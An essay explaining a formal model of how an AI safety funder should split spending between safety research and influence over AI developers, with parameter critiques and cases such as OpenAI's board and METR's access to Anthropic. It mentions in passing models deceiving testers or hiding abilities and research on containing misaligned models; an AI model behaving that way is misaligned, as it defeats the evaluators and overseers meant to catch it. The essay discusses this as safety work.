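# Dividing AI Safety Spending Between Research and Influence Over AI Developers

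## The funder's choice and the model built to study it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For about two decades, philanthropists have funded efforts to lower the risk that its arrival ends in catastrophe. Some of their money pays for technical safety research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and some pays for influence over the organisations that build AI, through board seats, company shares, legislation or personal connections. A fund with a fixed sum to give away this year has to decide how to divide it between the two.

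Suppose the fund has $10 million and spends it all on research. After some years, its researchers have a method that reliably catches a model deceiving its testers, but the check adds two months to every launch. The developer closest to AGI has a rival one month behind, has never met the researchers and isn't legally required to run the check, so it skips the check. Now suppose the fund spends the $10 million on influence instead. The head of the leading developer trusts the fund's people and has promised to hold back any model they think is dangerous, but they don't know how to tell whether a model is dangerous.

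Real developers showed signs of both gaps in 2026. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to June. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety framework, the document in which a developer lists the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Their competitors' frameworks were public and free to copy, so a missing blueprint can't be the whole explanation. Four higher-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had tried to guard against the worst outcomes, but reviewers judged their attempts "entirely inadequate". The best grade any company got for existential safety was a D+. The grades are the opinions of seven people, and a framework is more a company policy than a technique, so the grades illustrate the two gaps but don't measure the harm from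 either.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar distinction in an April 2020 talk, cited in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry. (The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good.) The EA Forum defines an alignment tax as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. Christiano described two approaches. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them agree on it together, which is roughly influence. The other is to reduce the tax by making better algorithms, which is roughly research. In his framing the two are linked, because developers need less persuasion to pay a smaller tax.

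None of this settles how a funder should divide spending between research and influence over AI developers. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents the most complete formal model relevant to this question.

### Research and influence as stocks

Cook and Corlouer borrow the distinction between flows and stocks from economics. A flow is an amount per year, such as a grant budget or a salary bill. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, which grows with spending and shrinks over time. Yearly spending is a flow, and research and influence are stocks. The distinction matters because AGI, in their model, arrives at a particular time, and what helps is the knowledge and control people have at that time. Money spent ten years earlier helps only to the extent that what it paid for is still useful.

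Cook and Corlouer define the research stock as the community's ability to make AGI a success if it had complete control over the system. By "the community" they mean the people and donors who work together on AI risk. The stock includes technical knowledge about safety, skilled safety researchers, and safe models that the community controls and can deploy. "Complete control" does not include the power to delay deployment indefinitely. If it did, the community could wait for the research to catch up, and the amount that existed today would hardly matter.

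The influence stock is how much control the same community has over AGI development. Cook and Corlouer include both "soft" means of control, such as personal connections, and "hard" means, such as passing policy. The other stock describes how well things would go if that community were in control.

A funder can have a lot of influence over a developer but much less over AGI. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in 2026 that they endorse the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the chief executive of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that all of these statements are conditional on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms, and that no company has committed to going first. So a funder with the full confidence of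 one of these companies would still have only modest influence in the sense that Cook and Corlouer intend.

They measure both stocks in "quality-adjusted relevant effort units", which they describe as semi-arbitrary. An hour of an expert's work counts for more than an hour of a novice's, and work that no longer matters counts for nothing. These units are enough to track whether a stock is growing, but they give no natural exchange rate between the stocks, so the user of the model has to judge how much a unit of research is worth relative to a unit of influence.

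Plenty of real grants don't sit neatly on either side.

Safety evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. They require research to design a good test, and influence to get a developer to run it and hold back a model that fails. For example, the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, which better tests would not achieve. A grant to an evaluation group may well pay for both the test and the access needed to run it.

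Training programmes are harder to classify as research or influence. Their obvious product is skilled researchers, whom Cook and Corlouer include in the research stock. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the London research group that published their model, runs a summer fellowship. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, former fellows have gone on to the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, two technical safety groups, and to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. A trainee who joins an AI company may add to research through her work and to influence through her colleagues. The funder only partly controls this split, since much of it depends on where trainees later take jobs.

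Cook and Corlouer treat field-building, which means attracting people and attention to a subject, in two ways. They count community building, and spreading ideas about AI risk among developers, as spending on influence. But one reason they give for why research might become cheaper over time is that a developed field attracts better talent, so the same conference could count as research or as influence. When they sorted the past grants of Open Philanthropy, then the largest donor in the area, they assigned each grant a rough research fraction and an influence fraction, which seems sensible. A funder who wants to compare her split with theirs should sort her grants the same way. If she counts all field-building as research and they count it as influence, the two splits could differ a good deal even when the money goes to identical projects.

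Shares in a developer are also hard to classify. In 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, invested in Anthropic, committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation and gave Carnegie Mellon University $3 million for a new laboratory. These decisions were based partly on advice from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which reports them in its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. The laboratory counts as research, and the foundation counts as field-building because it exists to grow a research field. The stake in Anthropic adds to influence if it gives the holder some say in what the company does. Otherwise it is an ordinary investment, which may pay for grants later.

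### Where the model came from

Corlouer began the project at a summer fellowship in 2021. Cook was a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk that year and then joined its staff, and the Center paid for Corlouer to continue the project with Cook part-time. The model they produced has trouble classifying training programmes such as the fellowship where Corlouer started. They published the result on 24 October 2022.

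The Center on Long-Term Risk has a narrower concern than AI safety as a whole. It works to reduce s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering, which are futures where a significant fraction of all sentient beings are stuck in intense misery. The Center believes that advanced AI is the most likely route to such a future. Funding work against AI-caused suffering first prompted the model. That area of philanthropy had roughly one large funder, and few people outside effective altruism worked on the problem. The Center wrote that the main purpose of Cook's reports that year was to inform its own priorities.

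The published version covers AGI risk in general, which has more donors, so the assumption of a single funder fits less well. It came with a code notebook in which any funder could replace the inputs with their own. Users also choose what "success" means: that AGI causes no existential catastrophe, that it shares human values, or that it brings about no s-risk. The model works the same way under each definition, but the best split between research and influence may differ, because a funder who fears mass suffering may need different research and a different kind of influence over developers than one who fears extinction.

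The paper is mostly about timing. Cook and Corlouer wanted to know what share of its capital a funder should spend each year, and they thought the current rate was too low. The same calculation also determines how to divide spending between research and influence, because the funder in their model sets a separate annual rate for each.

Earlier writers concentrated on timing. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that, other things equal, work should be done early and should favour risks that might arrive early, since more people will be available to deal with later ones. Trammell (2020) found that a philanthropist more patient than the other funders of the same cause often does best to invest everything and wait. Both treat work on a problem as broadly one kind of activity, while Cook and Corlouer divide it into two.

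### From money to a probability of success

The model is a series of linked steps, starting with the funder's money. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence, and the rest earns a return. Saving is therefore a third option each year, so spending on research or influence is worthwhile only if it is better than saving the money.

Spending then adds to the stocks of research and influence, but doubling a year's spending on either less than doubles that year's growth, because the best opportunities go first. Both stocks also shrink over time, as research goes out of date when the technology changes and influence fades when the developers the funder knows fall behind the ones it doesn't. What the funder already has can affect the cost of adding more. A good reputation may make further influence easier to gain, and a large body of research may either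 give newcomers more to work on or leave them with too much background reading. Influence also becomes more expensive as companies, governments and other interested parties start competing for AI developers' attention.

The model then combines the two stocks into a single number, which Cook and Corlouer call preparedness. It measures how ready the community would be if AGI arrived at that moment. The user chooses how much weight research gets relative to influence and how well one can substitute for the other. If they are close substitutes, a funder can spend on whichever is cheaper. If they are poor substitutes, as in the story of the willing developer with no method to adopt, the scarcer stock limits preparedness, so the next dollar should probably go there.

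The model then converts preparedness into a probability that AGI goes well, using an S-shaped curve. At the bottom of the curve, the community is so unready that a bit more preparation barely helps. In the middle, each addition helps a lot. Near the top, more preparation adds little because AGI is likely to go well anyway. The difficulty of the safety problem determines where the community is on the curve today and how steep the curve is.

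All this gives a chance of success for each year in which AGI might arrive. Nobody knows which year that will be, so the user enters timelines, which give a probability for each year. The model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives in a given year by the chance that it goes well if it does, then adds up the results over all years. Later years count for somewhat less, mainly because some other disaster might happen before AGI arrives. The funder tries to make the total as large as possible.

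Some invented figures show how the last step can affect the split. Suppose AGI will arrive in either 2030 or 2040, with even odds, and the current plan gives a 20% chance of success in the first case and 50% in the second. If we ignore the discount for later years, the overall chance is 35%. The funder considers moving money from research to influence over the next few years. She expects the benefit to come quickly and then fade, so that the chance of success rises to 26% for 2030 and falls to 46% for 2040. The overall chance becomes 36%. But if she thinks 2040 is three times as likely as 2030, and her views of research and influence stay the same, the move lowers the overall chance from 42.5% to 41%.

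The model can also include a fire alarm, a recognised warning that AGI is close, after which the funder can quickly spend some of its remaining money on research or influence. This keeps savings useful until AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer leave the fire alarm out of their main results.

The computer searches for the best schedule, meaning the amounts to spend on research and on influence in every year from now on. It has to choose these amounts together, because a dollar spent on influence this year leaves less for research next year, and a stock built too early will have partly decayed by the time anyone needs it.

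Cook and Corlouer assume throughout that one funder controls all the money the community has set aside for AI risk, which they put at $4 billion. They derived this figure from an estimate that $32.3 billion in total wealth was committed to effective altruism. Of that, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

If one funder provides all the money, the funder's split between research and influence is also the field's split. For a donor who holds 1% of the money, the two can differ. If the field should spend half its money on research and half on influence, and everyone else has put 80% into research, this donor should give her entire 1% to influence rather than divide it evenly. This assumes the other donors don't respond to her decision by changing their own giving, but they may.

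## How spending builds the stock of safety research

Cook and Corlouer use one equation for the growth of the research stock, R:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = x_R^{\eta_R} \cdot R^{\alpha_R} + \lambda_R \cdot R$$

The left side is how fast the stock changes, in units per year. On the right, x_R is the funder's yearly research spending in millions of dollars, and η_R, the returns exponent, determines how quickly extra spending within a year loses its effect. The term with α_R, the stock feedback, makes new research cheaper or more expensive depending on how much already exists. The last term is depreciation, a fixed proportion of the stock each year, so λ_R is negative. The influence stock follows an equation of the same form, with an additional factor for competition.

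Cook set η_R at 0.3 (90% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.6), α_R at 0 (−1.5 to 1) and λ_R at −0.03 (−0.2 to −0.01). He wrote that he had thought about each of the model's parameters for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more", and that Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse the numbers.

When α_R is 0, the existing stock doesn't affect how much new spending adds. Spending $100 million a year then adds 100^0.3, or about 4, units a year before depreciation. Doubling the budget to $200 million raises this to 4.9 units, 1.23 times as much, and raising it tenfold to $1 billion only doubles the original 4 units. But the exponent applies to each year separately, and each year starts again with the best opportunities, so spreading $100 million over two years yields about 1.6 times as much as spending it in one. The table gives these ratios across Cook's range, ignoring depreciation.

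| η_R | Output if yearly spending doubles | Output if yearly spending rises tenfold | Output of a fixed sum over two years instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | 1.26 times | 1.87 times |
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 2.0 times | 1.62 times |
| 0.6 | 1.52 times | 4.0 times | 1.32 times |

A funder dividing a budget cares most about what the next million buys. With η_R at 0.3, an extra million adds a fifth as much research when research spending is $100 million a year as when it is $10 million. So a funder who already spends heavily on research may do better to put the next million into influence, even if she thinks research matters more overall. The curve is infinitely steep at zero spending, so the best split in the model always includes some money for research, as long as research has any weight. That result comes from the choice of a power function and isn't evidence about safety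 research.

The model also needs a figure for the stock of research in 2022. Cook and Corlouer date the field from 2005, when the Singularity Institute switched to AI safety. They estimate that the field had spent $198 million on research by 2022, with spending growing 25% a year. That implies spending of about $0.9 million in 2005 and $40 million in 2022, and putting each year's spending through the equation gives a stock of roughly 27 units. But the equation also implies that the field produced only three times as much research in 2022 as in 2005, which is hard to believe. With η_R at 0.6, the ratio is nearly ten, which seems more plausible. A positive α_R would also raise the ratio.

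The depreciation rate also has problems. At −0.03, research has a half-life of about 23 years. To get a feel for the rate, Cook and Corlouer asked how much research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, and guessed between 1% and 30%. They divided the natural logarithm of each fraction by 38 years and printed −0.12 for both, but the result for 30% should be −0.03. They also seem to have miscounted the years, since 2050 is 28 years after 2022. Using 28 gives rates from −0.16 to −0.04, or half-lives of about 4 to 16 years, and their chosen rate is outside that range. It may still be reasonable for the whole stock, since more general research should last longer than work on one kind of system. A funder whose grants mostly concern current language models should probably assume faster depreciation.

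### Testing the guesses against growth economics

Economists have used almost the same equation for three decades. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed it because earlier models predicted that countries with more researchers would grow faster and faster, and the record of industrialised countries didn't bear this out. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate it. If A is the level of a technology and E is research effort, their version rearranges to:

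$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \cdot E^{\eta} \cdot A^{1-\beta}$$

Here θ is a constant, η corresponds to η_R, and 1−β corresponds to α_R. The equation has no depreciation term. Because these parameters match, a funder can check Cook's guesses against fields with decades of data.

His η_R agrees fairly well with published estimates. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled published estimates of the exponent on research inputs and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Earlier estimates collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.10 to 0.85, many of them below 0.5.

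Studies of individual grants also find diminishing returns, though mostly milder ones. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) examined 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. The number of papers rose with grant size with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.84, depending on the discipline, and the number of highly cited papers with an exponent between 0.22 and 0.43. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) cites a finding that a 10% larger laboratory budget brings 7.5% more articles, an exponent of about 0.76. In *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, the exponent for an individual investigator's total funding is 0.33 for the quantity of publications and −0.11 for their quality. If safety depends on a few excellent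 results, the lower exponents for highly cited papers and for quality are probably the better guide.

These grant studies describe what happens when one researcher or laboratory gets more money. A safety funder can also fund someone else, as Fortin and Currie recommend. They calculated that two small grants yield 20% more highly cited papers than one grant of twice the size. So for a whole field, the exponent depends partly on how good the next researcher is. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) asked American professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties, and inferred from their answers how productive they believed they were. By that measure, a researcher at the 90th percentile of a major field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th.

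With a spread that wide, a funder who could rank applicants perfectly would soon have funded the best ones, and her returns would then fall steeply. A funder who couldn't rank them at all would get about the same quality from her second $10 million as from her first, so her returns would start lower and fall more slowly. Fortin and Currie found little evidence that agencies can predict which researchers will do best, since researchers whose grants grew didn't go on to have more impact.

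Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that giving money and time to the most productive researchers could raise total scientific output by about 160%, which they regard as a plausible upper bound. With η_R at 0.3, achieving the same gain through spending alone would take about 24 times the budget. In their model a 40% increase in funding would be enough, but the model assumes constant returns for each researcher, so it can't be used to test whether returns diminish. If the true gain is even a tenth of their estimate, a funder might achieve more by choosing research grants better than by moving a few percent of her budget between research and influence.

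Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) point out in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that duplicated work and a shortage of talent should hurt more when a field doubles its research within a year than when it grows gradually. Cook and Corlouer use an exponent of 0.3 in both cases, though they acknowledge that grantmakers can make later spending more productive by seeding new projects. A fund that plans to expand its research budget over a decade can reasonably use a higher exponent than one that must spend a windfall within a year.

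The evidence on α_R is much harder to interpret. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the American economy halves about every 13 years, and that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. But they define research productivity as percentage growth per researcher, which falls even when α_R is 0. In that case, a constant number of researchers adds the same amount each year, and that amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. The declines would therefore point to a negative α_R only if they were faster than Cook and Corlouer's default of 0 already implies.

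Bloom and colleagues do report how fast the decline is. Their β is 3.4 for the whole economy and 0.2 for chips, which would make α_R −2.4 and 0.8. The first α_R is well outside Cook's range. But they assume that doubling research effort doubles the flow of ideas, so their η is 1, and a different η gives a different β. American research effort grew 4.3% a year from the 1930s, which counts as only 1.3% if η is 0.3. Economic productivity growth also slowed by about 0.8% a year, so research productivity fell by about 2.1% a year. Dividing that by average productivity growth of 1.5% gives a β of about 1.4 and an α_R of about −0.4. The same correction raises α_R for chips to about 0.9. Both values are now inside Cook's range. Because the estimate of α_R depends on the assumed η_R, a funder shouldn't take the two from different studies.

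*Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (2018) conflicts with the economy-wide figure. Averaging across published studies, Neves and Sequeira found that the exponent on existing knowledge is just below 1, so doubling the stock nearly doubles what new effort produces. The effect was smaller when studies covered only rich economies or measured knowledge by something other than patents. The estimates probably disagree partly because the studies measure different things, and patents can multiply while productivity barely moves. Neither patents nor productivity is a good proxy for the ability to make AGI go well. Erdil and colleagues also warn that, in practice, there may be no measure of research input that predicts progress significantly better than assuming that input has no effect. An α_R of 0 with a wide interval therefore seems about right.

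### Serial and parallel research

Cook and Corlouer interpret α_R as measuring how far researchers can divide up the work. Research is parallel when existing results split a problem into pieces that many people can tackle at once, with less background knowledge. For example, if one team works out how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, twenty others can try the test on different kinds of model. Research is serial when progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve, and everyone else has to wait. Doubling the stock makes each later dollar add 1.41 times as much to the stock if α_R is 0.5, but only 0.71 times as much if α_R is −0.5.

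They compared both settings with their default of 0 and found that the funder should spend faster in either case. This makes sense for parallel research, because early work makes all later work cheaper. The serial result surprised them more, and they left it for future study.

One possible explanation is that their test changes how productive research is today as well as how its productivity changes as the stock grows. At a stock of 27 units, setting α_R to −0.5 immediately divides the output of every research dollar by about five, and setting it to 0.5 multiplies the output by about five. Research is therefore very expensive from the start in the serial case, and a funder who is far from prepared might respond by spending more. Replacing R with R divided by its current value would separate the two effects, because research would then cost the same today whatever the value of α_R. The serial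 result is a weak reason to hurry until somebody runs that version.

If safety research is serial, each unit costs more than the last, so other things equal the funder should move money towards influence as the stock grows. If it is parallel, she should put more into research early on. A field may also change from one to the other. Cook and Corlouer suggest allowing for this by letting α_R depend on the size of the stock. Bloom and colleagues found some evidence of such a change in medicine, where research productivity in two categories of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined. AI safety is young enough that its research productivity could still be rising.

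### Research the funder doesn't pay for

Company safety teams, universities and government institutes produce safety research too. The equation leaves them out, and Cook and Corlouer expect this to be the model's biggest weakness, especially for people who think AGI is a long way off. They propose adding a term, y_R(t), for the amount of research that others contribute each year:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = x_R^{\eta_R} \cdot R^{\alpha_R} + \lambda_R \cdot R + y_R(t)$$

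Without this term, users can approximate outside research only crudely. They can make λ_R positive, so that the stock grows by itself, but then it eventually grows without limit. They can also raise the discount rate to allow for the chance that someone else solves the problem first. A more radical option, which Cook and Corlouer mention but don't develop, is to assume that the funder's money only speeds up progress that would happen anyway.

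They argue that, roughly, outside research is either small enough to ignore or so large that the funder's own spending doesn't matter. That seems wrong for the choice between research and influence. Suppose companies produce plenty of safety research but don't always use it. The research stock will be large whatever the funder does, and if research and influence are poor substitutes, her money will do more good spent on influence. Her total spending may matter as much as before, but the best split will shift toward influence.

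The proposed term also favors the funder's research spending because it counts outside research separately, so her $100 million still adds about 4 units a year. If others already spend $300 million a year looking for the same ideas, and diminishing returns apply to the combined $400 million, yearly output rises from 5.5 units without her to 6.0 with her. She then adds half a unit, an eighth of what the separate term gives. The more her grants overlap with other people's work, the closer her contribution is to this lower figure.

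Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, provide some evidence about overlap. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways to use human feedback in training, and 24% were attempts to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings. Only one was about deliberately creating a misaligned model to study it. None was mainly about risks from interactions between AI systems, or about limiting the damage a misaligned model could do, though academics and nonprofits had begun to explore both.

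Delaney and colleagues also considered whether companies would have reason to fill the gaps, since some safety research improves a company's reputation, helps it comply with regulation or makes its products more useful. They expected little change in research on deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the outset. A count of papers doesn't measure their value and omits research that companies keep private. The companies may also have changed their priorities since July 2024. Still, a funder could repeat the analysis with current papers and estimate y_R separately for each area.

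In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that AI developers underinvest in safety research because they pay large costs up front while much of the benefit goes to others, and because they are racing for market share. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and recommends an insurance mandate, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about spillovers is standard economics. It suggests that philanthropists should fund research that is useful to every developer but not profitable for any of them. Private research can still contribute to a good outcome if the company that did it is the one that builds AGI.

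### When AI systems do the research

Cook and Corlouer mention that AI assistants could speed up safety research, and suggest modelling this by making research cheaper over time. They didn't expect this change to affect their results much. That expectation looks less justified now that AI systems can write code, run experiments and propose the next ones.

The exponents discussed so far come from research by people, so they are only a starting point for research by AI. How much to adjust them depends on how AI helps. If AI halves the cost of research effort, $100 million pays for experiments that used to cost $200 million. With η_R at 0.3, output rises only 1.23 times, because the additional experiments test less promising ideas. But if AI makes every experiment twice as informative, perhaps by choosing better ones, output doubles, which would otherwise take a tenfold increase in the budget.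 A test in which an AI finishes a coding task in half the time is mostly evidence that AI lowers the cost of research effort. Evidence that AI chooses better experiments than experts do would be far more valuable to a safety funder.

AI could also change η_R. Bloom and colleagues attribute diminishing returns partly to a shortage of talent and partly to duplication. Copying a model removes the talent shortage, since the thousandth copy is as able as the first, and the enormous spread in productivity among human researchers suggests this could matter a lot. But copies of the same model are likely to have similar ideas, which would make duplication worse. The copies also need computing power for their experiments, an input that Erdil and colleagues say is easy to overlook when measuring research effort. Researchers could estimate η_R for AI by giving the same open safety problem to 10, 100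 and 1,000 agents and grading the results. If each tenfold increase in agents doubles the value of the results, η_R is about 0.3 for AI as well.

AI weakens one reason to expect α_R to be negative, because a model can get through the background reading very quickly. But AI doesn't remove bottlenecks where one result has to come before the next. If it speeds up everything else, the remaining research will be more serial than before.

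Safety research probably depreciates faster than Cook and Corlouer's rate implies. Their rate is per calendar year, but safety research goes out of date because AI systems change. If AI-assisted development produces three years of change in one, −0.03 becomes −0.09 and the half-life falls from 23 years to less than 8. The loss may also be sudden. Erdil and colleagues tracked the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024 and found a gradual upward trend with one conspicuous jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. A similar switch in how companies build AI could make a large part of the safety stock obsolete in a year. But cheap AI labour could repeat old experiments on the new systems and so recover more of the loss.

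AI systems that can do safety research may change research most in the last months before AGI. For the period after a fire alarm, Cook and Corlouer set η_R at 0.05, so doubling the money adds less than 4% to research output. They expected that only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading developer, would have the information and tools to make progress. If AI systems can do that work, a lack of skilled people would no longer be the main constraint, and late research could be much more productive than they assumed. But the developer would probably still own the best systems and the computers they run on. An outside funder might be unable to buy time on them at any price, and would then have to rely on influence to get the developer to use them for safety research.

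## How spending buys influence and how influence fades

Cook and Corlouer model influence with almost the same equation as research. The influence stock, I, grows with the funder's yearly influence spending, x_I, in millions of dollars:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = x_I^{\eta_I} \cdot I^{\alpha_I} \cdot c(t) + \lambda_I \cdot I$$

The new term, c(t), is the competition factor, which falls as rivals seek influence over the same developers. The rest of the equation is easier to follow with c(t) kept at 1, its value in 2015.

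Cook set η_I at 0.2 (90% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5), α_I at 0.3 (−0.75 to 1) and λ_I at −0.25 (−3 to −0.15). Without new spending, this value of λ_I means influence falls by about 22% in a year and by half in 2.8 years, while research takes 23 years to halve. The interval for λ_I corresponds to half-lives from less than three months to 4.6 years.

Cook and Corlouer's published formula subtracts λ_I·I, although they define a negative λ_I as a loss. The two minus signs cancel, so influence would grow by itself at 25% a year. They clearly meant a loss, because they give the half-life and explain why influence fades. The term needs a plus sign, as in their equation for research.

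### What the equation implies

Cook and Corlouer assume that returns diminish faster for influence than for research because the prices of influence vary so widely. They put a community builder at about $100,000 a year and an investment large enough to sway an AI company at about $100 million. With η_I at 0.2, the best fifth of a year's spending produces 72% of that year's gain, and doubling the budget adds only 15%. Raising the budget a thousandfold, from the price of the community builder to that of the investment, multiplies the gain by four. This rate of diminishing returns may be about right for a large funder who has already hired every good community builder. It's a poor guide to a single purchase such as a board seat, which usually has one price, so half the money may buy nothing.

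The feedback, α_I, could be positive or negative. A good reputation makes people more willing to trust a funder and may bring her offers from insiders that strangers never hear about. But she may also run out of easy opportunities, or people may become suspicious of the power she is gaining. Cook and Corlouer thought the positive effects were stronger. If α_I is 0.3, a funder with ten units of influence gains twice as much influence from the same spending as a funder with one. A small donor may therefore do better to support a group that developers already trust than to start her own.

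The top of Cook's range for α_I, which is 1, can't hold for long, because anyone who spent more than about $1,000 a year would see their influence grow exponentially forever.

If a funder spends the same amount every year, her influence levels off when new gains only replace losses. With c at 1, that level is:

$$I^* = \left(\frac{x_I^{\eta_I}}{|\lambda_I|}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha_I)}$$

At Cook's values, spending $10 million a year eventually sustains 14 units of influence, and $100 million sustains 27. Ten times the spending therefore gives about twice the influence, almost the same ratio as for research. The feedback makes up for most of the difference in yearly returns. But influence gets roughly halfway to its new level in four years, while research takes 23.

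Influence also costs more to keep than research. Cook and Corlouer estimate that the field had spent $167 million on influence by 2022, with spending starting in 2015 and growing 40% a year. With c at 1, that would have built about 12 units of influence, which would take about $5.8 million a year to keep, while keeping the field's 27 units of research would take about $0.5 million. If influence faded twice as fast, keeping it would cost 32 times as much, about $187 million a year, because doubling the yearly gain takes 32 times the money when the exponent is 0.2.

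The 32-fold figure is too precise to trust, but a funder comparing two ways to gain influence should still consider both each option's cost and how long its influence would last.

### Board seats and shares

A board seat gives its holder a vote on a company's biggest decisions, including who runs it, and some right to information. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) bases the case for the grant more on this partnership than on what the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

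Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was large for the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got an eighth as much over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). But Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

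At first the seat brought considerable influence, since Karnofsky was one of four directors OpenAI listed in early 2018. He left in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, but Open Philanthropy's claim to a seat had lapsed.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within about five days. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board, and OpenAI announced a new one made up of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, with a non-voting observer from Microsoft. Fortune (2024) reported in March 2024 that Altman was rejoining the board.

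Toner later said that Altman had withheld information for years and that the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, according to Fortune (2024). The Decoder reported that Taylor and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's allegations and cited an outside investigation by a law firm. If Toner is right, the directors had the power to fire Altman but often lacked the information they needed to supervise him.

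At Cook's rate of depreciation, about 40% of the grant's influence would have remained in November 2023, more than three and a half years after the funding period ended. The actual loss was much more sudden. Toner and her colleagues had enough votes to remove the chief executive, but she lost her own vote a week later. Some influence may have survived in OpenAI's practices and in the people it hired while Karnofsky was there, but nobody has a good way to measure that.

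Shares may bring similar powers, depending on the terms, and a funder can sell them later. If the shares rise as fast as her other investments, the influence costs her no money, though she takes on the risk of concentrating her money in one company. The model nevertheless treats a $100 million investment as money spent.

Investors who worried about AI risk supplied much of Anthropic's early money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of AI safety, led its first large round in 2021, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested in that round. Bankman-Fried's FTX bought a stake in 2022, which its bankruptcy administrators sold in 2024 to repay creditors. Investors who keep their shares can still lose influence when a company issues new ones. A 10% stake shrinks to 4.4% after five rounds that each give new investors 15% of the company.

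In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. One would expect safety-minded investors to protect such commitments, so this is some evidence that the early investors' money bought little control. But they may have agreed with the decision, or Anthropic might have made it sooner without them. Shareholders also profit from a company's growth, which gives them a reason not to press for a pause.

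### Staff and outside evaluators

Helping safety-minded people get jobs at AI companies is much cheaper, because the funder pays for training or career advice and the developer pays the salaries. Staff see how the company works and can refuse to do something they think is dangerous. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees proved more powerful than its board, though they used that power to bring Sam Altman back after the board fired him.

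This influence disappears when people leave, change teams or change their minds. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new alignment team. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Sometimes influence moves to a new developer, as when a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic.

Outside evaluators get information about a developer's models but have no vote in its decisions. Until recently they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this isn't enough because a model may cause harm while the company is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo does this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument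 is convincing.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories.

The labour for such work is cheap. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and took no payment from the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a person-year, or roughly $250,000 if a person-year costs $500,000. But a newcomer probably couldn't have bought the same access for that sum. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports,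 and had raised commitments of about $71 million for all its work in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic seems to have given METR this access because it trusted METR after the earlier work, which would mean a positive α_I.

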